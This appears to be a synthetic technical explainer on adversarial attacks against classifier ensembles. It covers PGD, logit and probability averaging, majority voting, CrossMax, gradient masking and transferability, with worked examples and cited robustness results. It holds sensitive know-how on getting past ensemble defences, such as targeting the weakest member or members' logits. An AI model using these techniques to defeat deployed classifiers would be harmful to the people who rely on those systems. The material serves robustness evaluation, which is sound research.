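# Adversarial attacks on model ensembles: why gradients fail and when evolutionary search works instead

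## Ensembles, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

An ensemble combines the outputs of several machine-learning models, called its members, into one prediction using a fixed rule. Engineers build ensembles because models that err on different inputs can correct one another, which usually makes the group somewhat more accurate than a typical member. An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for an input that a classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. Such attacks are older than modern neural networks. According to a taxonomy of the field by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers fooled linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently used gradients to construct misleading inputs for linear models and neural networks.

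Most of the best-known attacks still follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. These attacks often fail against an ensemble, which may be due to the rule that combines the members or to the members themselves. Testers may then turn to searches that need no gradient, such as evolutionary algorithms. However, a failed attack could mean either that the ensemble is robust or that the attack was poor.

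### Classifiers, margins and perturbations

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns one of $K$ classes. A neural network first computes a raw score for every class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and the softmax function then turns these into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong.

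For example, a model with the classes cat, dog and fox receives a photograph of a cat. Its logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The margin, the cat logit minus the dog logit, is 1.0. An attacker then changes the pixels slightly. The logits become 1.2, 1.5 and 0.1, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.50 and 0.12, the margin falls to −0.3, and the model predicts "dog".

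An adversarial example is usually defined as a valid image that the model misclassifies, at a distance of at most $\epsilon$ from an original that the model classifies correctly (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The bound $\epsilon$ most often limits the change to any single pixel (the $\ell_\infty$ distance). On CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour images in ten classes, a common choice is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong class (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses*).

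Testers report the outcome as robust accuracy or attack success rate. Suppose a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images still classified correctly, here 55%. Attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct images that the attack causes the model to misclassify, here 400 out of 950, or 42%. The two do not add up to 100% because their denominators differ, so comparing papers requires checking which denominator each one uses. Strictly, robust accuracy is accuracy under the worst perturbation within the bound. No attack is sure to find that perturbation, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, which a better attack could lower.

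### Projected gradient descent

The attack that most evaluations start from is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, normally the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which grows as the probability of the true class $y$ shrinks. The model's weights are $\theta$, the step size is $\alpha$, and the set of allowed perturbations is $\mathcal{S}$. The attacker computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss, keeps only the sign of that effect, and moves every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel that is past the bound back to it. With $\epsilon$ = 8/255 and $\alpha$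 = 2/255, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and moves upward every time reaches its upper bound of 0.531 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, and the projection would return it to 0.531.

PGD discards the size of each pixel's gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, but a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not move.

A gradient-based attack needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, so the attacker must have the model's weights, and every operation from the pixels to the final output must be differentiable. The gradient at the current point must also roughly predict how the loss will change over the next step. Gradient masking occurs when one of these conditions fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby. An ensemble's combining rule can cause it.

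The second condition held up well on single networks. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several individual images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients, and their experiments did not include ensembles. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

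### Three rules for combining the members

Let an ensemble have $M$ members, and let member $m$ produce logits $z^{(m)}$ and probabilities $p^{(m)}$. Three aggregation rules are in common use:

$$\text{mean of logits:}\quad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_k^{(m)}$$

$$\text{mean of probabilities:}\quad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

$$\text{majority vote:}\quad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j z_j^{(m)} = k\right]$$

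Many papers call the second rule "soft voting" and the third "hard voting", though only the third is a vote in the ordinary sense. With more than two classes, the winning class may have fewer than half the votes.

The choice of rule can decide the prediction. Li, Cheng and Gu (2026), in *StableTTA*, illustrate this with three logit vectors that yield a different class under each rule. Here is a set of outputs with the same property:

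| | Logits for classes 1, 2, 3 | Probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 2.0, 1.0, 2.1 | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 3 |
| Member B | 1.5, 0.6, 1.7 | 0.38, 0.15, 0.46 | 3 |
| Member C | 3.0, 4.5, 0.0 | 0.18, 0.81, 0.01 | 2 |
| Combined | 2.17, 2.03, 1.27 | 0.32, 0.37, 0.31 | 3 wins, 2 to 1 |
| Prediction | class 1 | class 2 | class 3 |

The rules disagree because they differ in how much influence one member can have. In a vote, class 3 wins because A and B each slightly prefer it. When probabilities are averaged, C's confidence in class 2 outweighs their slight preference, but no member can contribute more than $1/M$ to any class. Averaging logits has no such cap. It ranks the classes by the product of the members' probabilities, so a single member can keep a class from winning by giving it a probability near zero, as C does to class 3.

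*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) combined three CIFAR-10 models that had each undergone adversarial training, which means learning from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Summing the models' logits gave a robust accuracy of 51.9%. On the inputs produced by that attack, two of the models were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time and shifted the sum towards the wrong class. A majority vote gave a robust accuracy of 57.4%. Some of that gap may come from the difference in attacks, since a vote has no gradient and the experimenters had to attack it by other means.

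Designers still disagree about the best rule for combining members' outputs. *E-SMAD* (2026), a defence, averages logits because this keeps the relative size of the members' scores. Devvrit and colleagues objected to this property because it gives a confident member more weight, whether it is right or has been fooled. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) examined defences that had all reported their robustness with averaged probabilities. Robust accuracy measured under one rule does not carry over to another.

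A randomised ensemble does no combining. For each query it draws one member, and that member alone answers. In the definition of Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, member $i$ answers with a fixed probability $\alpha_i$, and the draw does not depend on the input, so an attacker cannot influence it. Accuracy on a single image is then an expected value,

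$$L(x, y, \alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i \,\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j f_i(x)_j = y\right]$$

where $f_i(x)$ holds the class scores of member $i$, and a perturbation counts as adversarial if it lowers $L$ at all. With two equally likely members, an input that fools one of them cuts the accuracy on that image from 1 to 0.5. The attraction is cost: *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) recommends the design where computing power is short, because only one model runs per query. There are mixed forms too. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) draws a random subset of its members and adds up their probabilities.

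### What the attacker can see

Which attacks are possible depends on how much the attacker knows about the target. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything, including the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. NIST includes adaptive attacks in this category, which are built for a particular defence with full knowledge of it. He et al. contrast them with static attacks, which use existing methods without regard to the defence. White-box access is a strong assumption, but testers make it to learn how the system performs against the worst opponent, and because PGD needs the weights.

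In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If the outputs include logits or probabilities, the attack is score-based, and the attacker can compute the margin after every query to see whether the last change helped. If they include only the final label, the attack is decision-based, and the attacker sees no change until the label flips. Evolutionary algorithms suit the black-box setting because, as Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, they rank candidates by a fitness value and need no analytic gradient. The efficiency of a black-box attack is normally measured in queries, and NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Gray-box cases fall between white-box and black-box, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

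These categories do not specify whether an attacker can read the output of each ensemble member or only the combined output. Suppose an attack moves a five-member vote from 5–0 to 3–2. The label has not changed, so an attacker who sees only the label cannot tell that the attack has made progress. An attacker who sees each member's output knows that flipping one more vote would change the label.

White-box attackers always have this information, and attacks designed for ensembles exploit it. At each step, one method of Devvrit and colleagues attacks the member that assigns the lowest probability to the true class among those that still classify the input correctly. Yu and colleagues reweight the members at each step by how easily each one's output can be changed, and showed that an ensemble with averaged logits can be fooled while most of its members are still right. Black-box attackers see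 only what the interface returns, and a tally of votes reveals far more than the winning class alone.

### Why ensembles were expected to resist, and transferability

Ensembles can defend against adversarial examples because an input that fools one member may not fool the rest. If the members vote, the attacker has to fool enough of them at once with the same perturbation. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) calls this substantially harder than fooling a single model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a small supporting theorem for ensembles with an odd number of members. If more than half of the members give the same verdict on every input within the perturbation bound, the majority vote cannot change within that bound, whatever the other members output.

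The theorem is sound, but it assumes the robust majority that a defender wants to obtain. Without one, the argument depends on the members failing independently. Suppose that in a two-class task a perturbation made for some other model fools each member with probability 0.3, independently. The probability that it fools a majority is 0.22 with three members and 0.16 with five. If it fools each member with probability 0.6, adding members helps the attacker, because the probability of fooling a majority rises from 0.65 with three members to 0.68 with five.

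Real models do not fail independently. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture. This is called transferability. One explanation, reported by NIST, is that models trained for the same task learn intersecting decision boundaries. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* cites a 2020 experiment in which texts altered to fool one type of neural network also fooled two others in 84.9% and 90.2% of cases.

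In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) measured lower but still substantial transfer rates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used an attack that takes a single gradient step, with a bound of 16/256. The network Inception v4 was wrong on 60.2% of the examples made from its own gradients and on 39.2% of those made for its predecessor, Inception v3. They drew the test images at random, so these rates include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The pattern reversed for an adversarially trained version of v3, which was wrong on 26.6% of the examples made from its own gradients and on 36.3% of those made for v4, a sign that its own gradient was misleading. Attacks that take many small steps, as PGD does, tend to transfer less well than single-step ones.

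*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) reports a similar result on tabular data. It tested classifiers that detect intrusions in network traffic against transferred adversarial examples. The ensembles, which used hard and soft voting, reached an average balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.87, lower than some of the single models.

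The vote of Devvrit and colleagues suggests that ensembles can still help, since it did slightly better than the best of its members, at 54.9%. The benefit depends on how differently the members fail. However, a white-box attacker does not have to rely on transfer, and can search directly for a perturbation that works on several members at once. He and colleagues did this against three detectors of adversarial inputs that were not designed to work together, and got past the combination with only slightly more distortion than the strongest detector required alone.

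### Other things called "ensemble"

The word turns up in three neighbouring senses, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what was tested.

"Ensemble adversarial training", the method of Tramèr and colleagues, produces one model, with no outputs to aggregate when it runs. Its training data include adversarial examples made on several other, fixed models, so that the model in training cannot weaken the attack it learns from. Training an actual ensemble on adversarial examples is a different procedure, despite the similar name. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) treats the whole ensemble as a single model during this training. *Learning from Peers* (2025) uses "collaborative ensemble adversarial training" to train the members of an ensemble that averages their probabilities.

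A surrogate ensemble is a set of substitute models assembled by an attacker who cannot access the target's weights. The attacker makes an example that fools the substitutes, then submits it to the target in the hope that it transfers. The target may well be a single model. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) is an early source for the technique.

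AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks that combines two improved versions of PGD, a third gradient-based method, and Square Attack, a black-box method limited to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models this way and, in all but one case, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. Three of the four attacks depend on the gradient, so only Square Attack can work unaided against an ensemble that has no gradient.

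## How combining the members' outputs removes or weakens the gradient

An ensemble that averages its members' outputs has a gradient. The training procedure in *Strength in Numbers*, for instance, uses the gradient of the averaged output to make new adversarial examples at every step. Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, write that "the gradient for an ensemble is undefined", and Devvrit and colleagues write that it "does not exist". Both groups combine their members by majority vote, for which the claim is nearly true.

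A gradient that exists may still be useless, and the chain rule shows how. With two classes, let $m_i(x)$ be the margin of member $i$, measured in logits. The ensemble turns these margins into one combined score $S$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x S = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i \,\nabla_x m_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial m_i}$$

Each member's network determines its gradient $\nabla_x m_i$, and the aggregation rule determines the weight $w_i$ on that gradient. Averaging logits gives every member the weight $1/M$. Averaging probabilities makes the weights depend on how confident each member is, and they can shrink almost to zero. Voting sets every weight to zero. CrossMax, a rule built from maxima and sorting, can make some weights negative, so that an attack pushes those members in the wrong direction.

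### Averaged logits

With averaged logits, the gradient of the combined margin is the mean of the members' gradients, and it exists wherever theirs do. (Common networks have kinks where the derivative is undefined, but an attack almost never lands exactly on one.)

PGD follows the cross-entropy loss of the combined output rather than the margin itself. For two classes the gradient of that loss is

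$$\nabla_x L = -(1-\bar p)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_x m_i$$

where $\bar p$ is the probability of the true class that softmax computes from the mean logits. The factor $1-\bar p$ is the same for every member and every pixel, so PGD discards it on taking the sign. As far as the attack is concerned, the ensemble is one wide network.

The attack can still fail if the members' gradients point in opposite directions and cancel. It can also fail because of rounding, a problem that single networks share. For any number of classes, Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy as

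$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{k \neq y} p_k \,\nabla_x z_k$$

When the model is nearly certain of the true class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0. Every coefficient in the formula is then close to 0, and limited numerical precision can make the whole gradient exactly zero. This is called softmax saturation, and it stops PGD, which needs a nonzero gradient to change any pixel.

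Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and each time ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images, with a bound of 0.031. Dividing all the logits by the same number changes no prediction, so the true robustness was the same in all four runs. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits alone gave a lower and much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy, which shows that a network can look robust merely because its logits are large.

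Gradient masking still disrupts tests of single networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that it affected every iterative attack using the cross-entropy loss on a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. One test used a bound of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy should have been zero. Under a variant of PGD with momentum, it was still 16%. Saturation would produce this result, but so would other kinds of masking.

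Saturation is fairly easy to deal with in an ensemble that averages logits. The only softmax comes after the averaging, so a tester can divide the mean logits by a constant before computing the loss, as with a single model.

### Averaged probabilities

An ensemble that averages probabilities applies a softmax inside every member, before the outputs meet. With two classes, member $i$ gives the true class the probability $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-m_i})$, and the combined score is the mean of these. Differentiating it gives

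$$\nabla_x S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i(1-p_i)\,\nabla_x m_i$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when a member is undecided and falls roughly exponentially as the member becomes more confident:

| Margin of the member | Probability of the true class | Factor $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |
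| 20 | 0.999999998 | 0.000000002 |

Suppose an ensemble contains one member with a margin of 1 and another with a margin of 20. The first has about 95 million times the weight of the second. If their own gradients are similar in size, the sum has the same sign as the first member's gradient at practically every pixel, so PGD in effect attacks only the first member. Neural networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, so adding the second member's contribution typically would not change the stored number.

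Fooling one member may be enough to fool the ensemble, but often it is not. Take three members with margins of 1, 20 and 20. Even if the attack makes the first one completely wrong, the average probability of the true class stays at about 0.67. The attacker must then fool a second member, but the other two contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The factor that scales each member's gradient depends only on the size of the margin, not its sign, so a member that has just become wrong keeps a large weight. At a margin of −3 its factor is 0.045, about 22 million times that of a member at 20, so PGD keeps pushing the member it has already fooled.

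Yu and colleagues derived a version for any number of classes. If a member gives the true class probability $p$ and the most likely wrong class probability $q$, its weight in the combined margin is $q(1+p-q)/M$. With two classes this becomes $2p(1-p)/M$; the 2 appears because a margin between two probabilities changes twice as fast as either probability. The cat classifier of the first section, with $p$ = 0.66 and $q$ = 0.24, would have a weight of $0.34/M$, and a member with $p$ = 0.999 and $q$ = 0.001 would have $0.002/M$.

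Changing the loss on the combined output does not solve the problem, which arises before the members' outputs are combined. For example, dividing the averaged probabilities by a constant does not change the ratio between the members' weights. An attacker has to use the members' logits instead. *Strength in Numbers*, whose ensembles average probabilities, used a different safeguard. It also tested the ensembles with adversarial examples made on separate models, to check that their robustness did not come from obscured gradients.

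Averaging the members' losses instead of their probabilities helps only partly. According to Ravikumar and colleagues, the most common attack on ensembles computes each member's loss gradient separately and takes the mean. Dbouk and Shanbhag show that, for two classes, each member's gradient contains the factor $1-p$. A confident, correct member still contributes almost nothing, with a factor of 0.0067 at a margin of 5. A member that is wrong by the same margin has a factor of 0.993, so the average gradient comes mostly from members the attack has already fooled. Ravikumar and colleagues observed that one member tends to dominate the average gradient and called this "gradient domination".

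### Majority vote

A vote counts only the class each member ranks first. A small change to the input normally changes none of these choices, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The count jumps, and its gradient is undefined, at inputs where a member's two highest classes are tied.

Averaging probabilities becomes more like voting as the members become more confident. When every margin is large, each member contributes nearly 1 or nearly 0, so the average amounts to a count of votes. The factor $p(1-p)$ in each member's gradient is then close to zero except near that member's decision boundary.

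Ravikumar and colleagues call the gradient "undefined", which is therefore right only at the jumps. A zero gradient is just as useless for PGD. If PGD starts at a random point within the bound, it returns that point, so every restart is one random guess. The difference between an undefined gradient and a zero one matters mainly to someone reading the results. A missing gradient usually makes the software stop with an error, whereas a gradient of zeros lets the attack run to the end, and the measured robust accuracy is high.

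*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes shattered gradients, which are "nonexistent or incorrect", as a kind of gradient masking. It found that seven of nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year relied on masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Designers still mask gradients on purpose. *CEAR* (2026) trains an ensemble to have smooth and diverse decision boundaries. At inference it adds noise to the members' logits to obscure their gradients, then combines the members by voting. The design also includes a method for certifying robustness, so its claim to be robust does not rest on masking alone. However, high accuracy against ordinary PGD would be weak evidence for such a defence, because the noise and the vote would hinder PGD even if adversarial examples remained.

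Yu and colleagues measured how much the rule matters by combining the same members in all three ways. They used CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.01 and took members from four methods (ADP, Dverge, GAL and TRS) that train the members of an ensemble to fail on different inputs. To attack the vote, they replaced it with a smooth approximation. The table shows the robust accuracy of ensembles of five members, first against PGD and then against the strongest attack in the study, their own reweighting attack:

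| Training method | Averaged logits: PGD, strongest | Averaged probabilities: PGD, strongest | Vote: PGD, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 2.0%, 0.9% | 7.1%, 0.7% | 12.4%, 0.6% |
| Dverge | 50.6%, 49.6% | 54.6%, 39.5% | 44.3%, 34.5% |
| GAL | 34.0%, 19.4% | 37.6%, 16.1% | 29.3%, 12.3% |
| TRS | 16.7%, 15.8% | 15.9%, 12.5% | 12.7%, 8.4% |

With averaged logits, PGD overestimated robustness by only about one percentage point for ADP, Dverge and TRS. With the other two rules, the error was between 3 and 15 points for the same members. For GAL, however, PGD overestimated robustness by almost 15 points even with averaged logits, probably because GAL trains its members' gradients to point in different directions, a problem that none of the three rules removes.

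A weak attack can also give the wrong ranking of combination rules. Under PGD, the Dverge ensemble is most robust when it averages probabilities, but under the stronger attack, averaging logits is better by ten points. A designer who relied on PGD would therefore choose the rule that makes the ensemble's weaknesses harder to find, even though it leaves the ensemble less robust.

### CrossMax and gradients that mislead

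Some rules produce a gradient that is neither zero nor tiny but points in an unhelpful direction. CrossMax, introduced by Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, is a good example. They wanted to stop an attacker from swaying the whole ensemble through one extremely confident member, as averaged logits allow. CrossMax works in three steps:

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit. Its favourite class now scores 0 and the others score less, so no member can dominate just by producing large numbers.
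2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member now gives it. This keeps a class from winning on the strength of a single enthusiastic member.
3. For each class, take the median of the members' scores, and predict the class with the highest result.

CrossMax takes the median score when the ensemble consists of separate models, and the $k$-th highest score when the members are classifiers attached to different layers of one network. The idea comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an exaggerated bid does not set the price.

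Here is the rule applied to the three members from the first section, on which the three standard rules disagreed:

| | Logits for classes 1, 2, 3 | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 2.0, 1.0, 2.1 | −0.1, −1.1, 0 | 0, −1.1, 0 |
| Member B | 1.5, 0.6, 1.7 | −0.2, −1.1, 0 | −0.1, −1.1, 0 |
| Member C | 3.0, 4.5, 0.0 | −1.5, 0, −4.5 | −1.4, 0, −4.5 |
| Median | | | −0.1, −1.1, 0 |

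CrossMax predicts class 3, as the vote did. Suppose that class 3 is correct and an attacker wants class 1. Member A prefers class 3 to class 1 by 0.1, and member B prefers it by 0.2. Call these leads $u_A$ and $u_B$. The combined margin of class 3 over class 1 is 0.1, and working back through the steps shows where that number comes from:

$$S = u_B - u_A = 0.2 - 0.1$$

B's lead has a weight of +1 and A's has a weight of −1. A's weight is negative because A gives class 1 the highest score of any member, and step 2 subtracts that score from the other members' scores. An attacker who follows this gradient lowers B's lead but raises A's, which makes A more confident in the correct class.

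The attack then gets stuck. While both leads are positive and below 1.5, the combined margin is $|u_A - u_B|$, which falls to zero when the leads are equal and cannot go lower. If the next step makes $u_B$ smaller than $u_A$, the gradient's signs reverse, and the attack moves back and forth around a tie. To succeed, the attacker has to lower both leads, for example to −0.1 and −0.2, where both members prefer class 1 and CrossMax predicts it too.

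Maxima, subtraction and sorting have derivatives almost everywhere, so the software returns an ordinary-looking gradient without a warning. Athalye and colleagues had anticipated such cases. They counted a gradient as shattered if following it does not lead to the highest loss, even when every operation is differentiable. Fort and Lakshminarayanan regarded part of the effect as an advantage. As an attacker raises a class's score, the $k$-th highest score may start to come from a different member, and they compared this to a game of cat and mouse.

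The published results do not show whether CrossMax makes an ensemble more robust or only masks its gradient. In one experiment, it combined ten networks that had no adversarial training. At a perturbation bound of 6/255, CrossMax gave 17 times the robust accuracy of standard ensembling on CIFAR-10, and 12 times on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. But these figures come from tests with two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, which a misleading gradient would also defeat.

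Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found clear evidence of gradient masking in the full defence, which combines the layers of one network. They replaced CrossMax with a plain mean, made adversarial examples for that altered model and tested them on the original defence. These examples cut its robust accuracy by more than a third compared with PGD run directly on the defence. If the defence's own gradient had been reliable, examples made for another model should not have worked better than the direct attack.

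Both CrossMax and the random noise that the defence adds to its inputs interfered with the gradient. Zhang and colleagues found that the defence's loss had many sharp spikes. When they held the noise constant, the loss became much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. Their test is less informative about the ensemble of ten separate networks, which used neither the noise nor the layers of a single model.

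### Three members whose sum cannot be fooled

A vote has no useful gradient, so testers often attack the sum of the members' logits and check whether the resulting input also changes the vote. Devvrit and colleagues wrote in 2020 that this was the only method in the literature for attacking voting ensembles. A small example shows that the method can fail completely.

Take a two-class task and three linear members. The attacker controls two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and may change each by at most 1 in either direction. The members' margins are

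$$m_1 = 0.5 + a, \qquad m_2 = 0.5 + b, \qquad m_3 = 0.5 - a - b$$

Adding them cancels both $a$ and $b$, so the summed margin is 1.5 for every input:

| $a$ and $b$ | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | right, 3 to 0 |
| −0.6 and −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | wrong, 2 to 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | right, 2 to 1 |

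The members' gradients with respect to $(a, b)$ are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), which add up to (0, 0). PGD on the sum therefore never moves, whatever its step size, number of steps or starting point. Rescaling the logits does not help, because the gradients cancel exactly rather than being rounded to zero. No input within the bound fools the sum, so PGD has not missed an adversarial example for it. However, $a = b = -0.6$ fools the vote, which is a different function.

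The vote is wrong whenever $a$ and $b$ are both below −0.5. This region covers one sixteenth of the allowed square, so a search that guesses at random and tests the vote directly needs 16 tries on average. Guessing works this well because there are only two inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the corresponding region may be far too small to hit by chance.

The same members also show how averaging probabilities lies between the two rules. With the margins as given, the average probability of the true class never falls below 0.56, so the ensemble that averages probabilities is robust too. Multiplying every logit by 10 doesn't change any member's prediction, or the decision of the sum or the vote, anywhere. But at $a = b = -0.7$ it lowers the average probability of the true class to 0.41, so the ensemble that averages probabilities is wrong there.

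Whether PGD finds this depends on where it starts. At $a = b = -0.1$, members 1 and 2 have the smaller margins and so the larger weights, and PGD lowers $a$ and $b$ until the attack succeeds. At $a = b = 0.1$, member 3 has 18 times the weight of either of the others, so PGD raises $a$ and $b$ as far as it can, fools only member 3 and ends with an average probability of 0.67. At $a = b = 0$, the three weights are equal and the gradients cancel, so PGD does not move.

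Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that PGD can fail for a related reason against randomised ensembles, which draw one member per query. They took two linear classifiers with opposite weights and the same positive bias, both of which classify the input $x = 0$ correctly. A perturbation within their bound fools one of the two and halves the expected accuracy. But the average of the members' loss gradients is exactly zero at $x = 0$, so PGD stays there. The proof requires a starting point where both members have the same score. From almost any other starting point, the gradients don't cancel, and PGD moves towards the boundary of one member. In the three-member example, the sum is flat everywhere, so no starting point gives PGD a gradient to follow.

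Attacking the sum can also lead a tester to underestimate the robustness of the vote. If the margins are 0.5, 0.5 and −2, the sum is −1, which misclassifies the input, but the vote is still right by 2 to 1, so the input should not count as a successful attack. Whatever function guides the search, the tester has to check the final input against the rule the ensemble uses.

The gradients of real networks cancel less completely, and the sum is often a tolerable guide. Devvrit and colleagues compared attacking the sum with their own attack on the weakest correct member, using the stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack for both. When three models had all been trained by the same method, attacking the sum reduced the vote's robust accuracy to 58.9%, and attacking the weakest member reduced it to 54.9%. When the three models had been trained by different methods, the figures were 65.2% and 57.3%,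 a gap about twice as large. With plain PGD, the two approaches were almost equal on this more varied ensemble, at 63.2% and 63.3%. Devvrit and colleagues also tried RayS, a black-box search that uses only the final label, on about 2,500 images. It reduced robust accuracy to 62.6%, lower than the strong gradient attack on the sum did, even though that attack had access to all the weights.

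## Why the members' gradients pull in different directions

A gradient attack can fail on an ensemble even when every member has a sound gradient, because one perturbation has to work on several members at once and their gradients may conflict. Sometimes no perturbation within the bound fools enough members, so the protection is real. In other cases such a perturbation exists, but the attack misses it by combining the gradients badly. A tester has to know which of these outcomes a given source of conflict causes.

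### One member dominates the sum

Suppose that brightening a pixel makes one member of a three-member ensemble much more likely to be wrong and the other two slightly more likely to be right. The members' gradients at that pixel are +5, −1 and −1. Their mean is +1, so PGD brightens the pixel, although darkening it would make two of the three members more likely to be wrong.

Whether this step is a mistake depends on the aggregation rule. If the numbers are rates of change of the members' margins and the ensemble averages logits, brightening the pixel lowers the combined margin, so the step is right. If the ensemble votes, the step helps against one member and hurts against two. A member may have a large gradient only because its logits are large, and the scale of its logits does not affect its vote. Domination by one member therefore makes gradient attacks on a voting ensemble harder without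 making the ensemble more robust.

Ravikumar and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks that vote. The first received ordinary images, and the other two received images whose pixel values had been reduced to one bit and two bits. For a CIFAR-10 image, they plotted the signs of each member's gradient and of the average gradient. The average gradient's signs were almost identical to the first member's, so the attack on the ensemble was in effect an attack on that member alone. The first member was also by far the least robust. At a bound of 0.01, the ensemble was 8.43 times as robust as that member, but only 1.30 and 1.36 times as robust as the other two.

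The plot covers a single image, but a comparison of attacks supports the same explanation. An attack that gave every member equal weight in setting the direction of each pixel's change succeeded up to 1.56 times as often as one that did not. The advantage was clear at small perturbation bounds and had mostly gone by about 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. This is probably because adversarial examples transferred better in the same experiments as the bound grew, so a perturbation aimed at one member became more likely to fool the others too.

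### Training members to disagree

Networks trained in the ordinary way tend to be fooled by the same adversarial examples. Ravikumar and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. About 90% of the PGD examples that fooled one network also fooled another. With a different training algorithm, the figure was 98%. Designers who want ensemble members to fail on different inputs therefore have to train them to do so.

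ADP, from Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, works on the members' outputs. For each training image it takes a member's probabilities, removes the true class and scales the remaining vector to length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the diversity of the ensemble is

$$D = \det\left(V^{\top} V\right)$$

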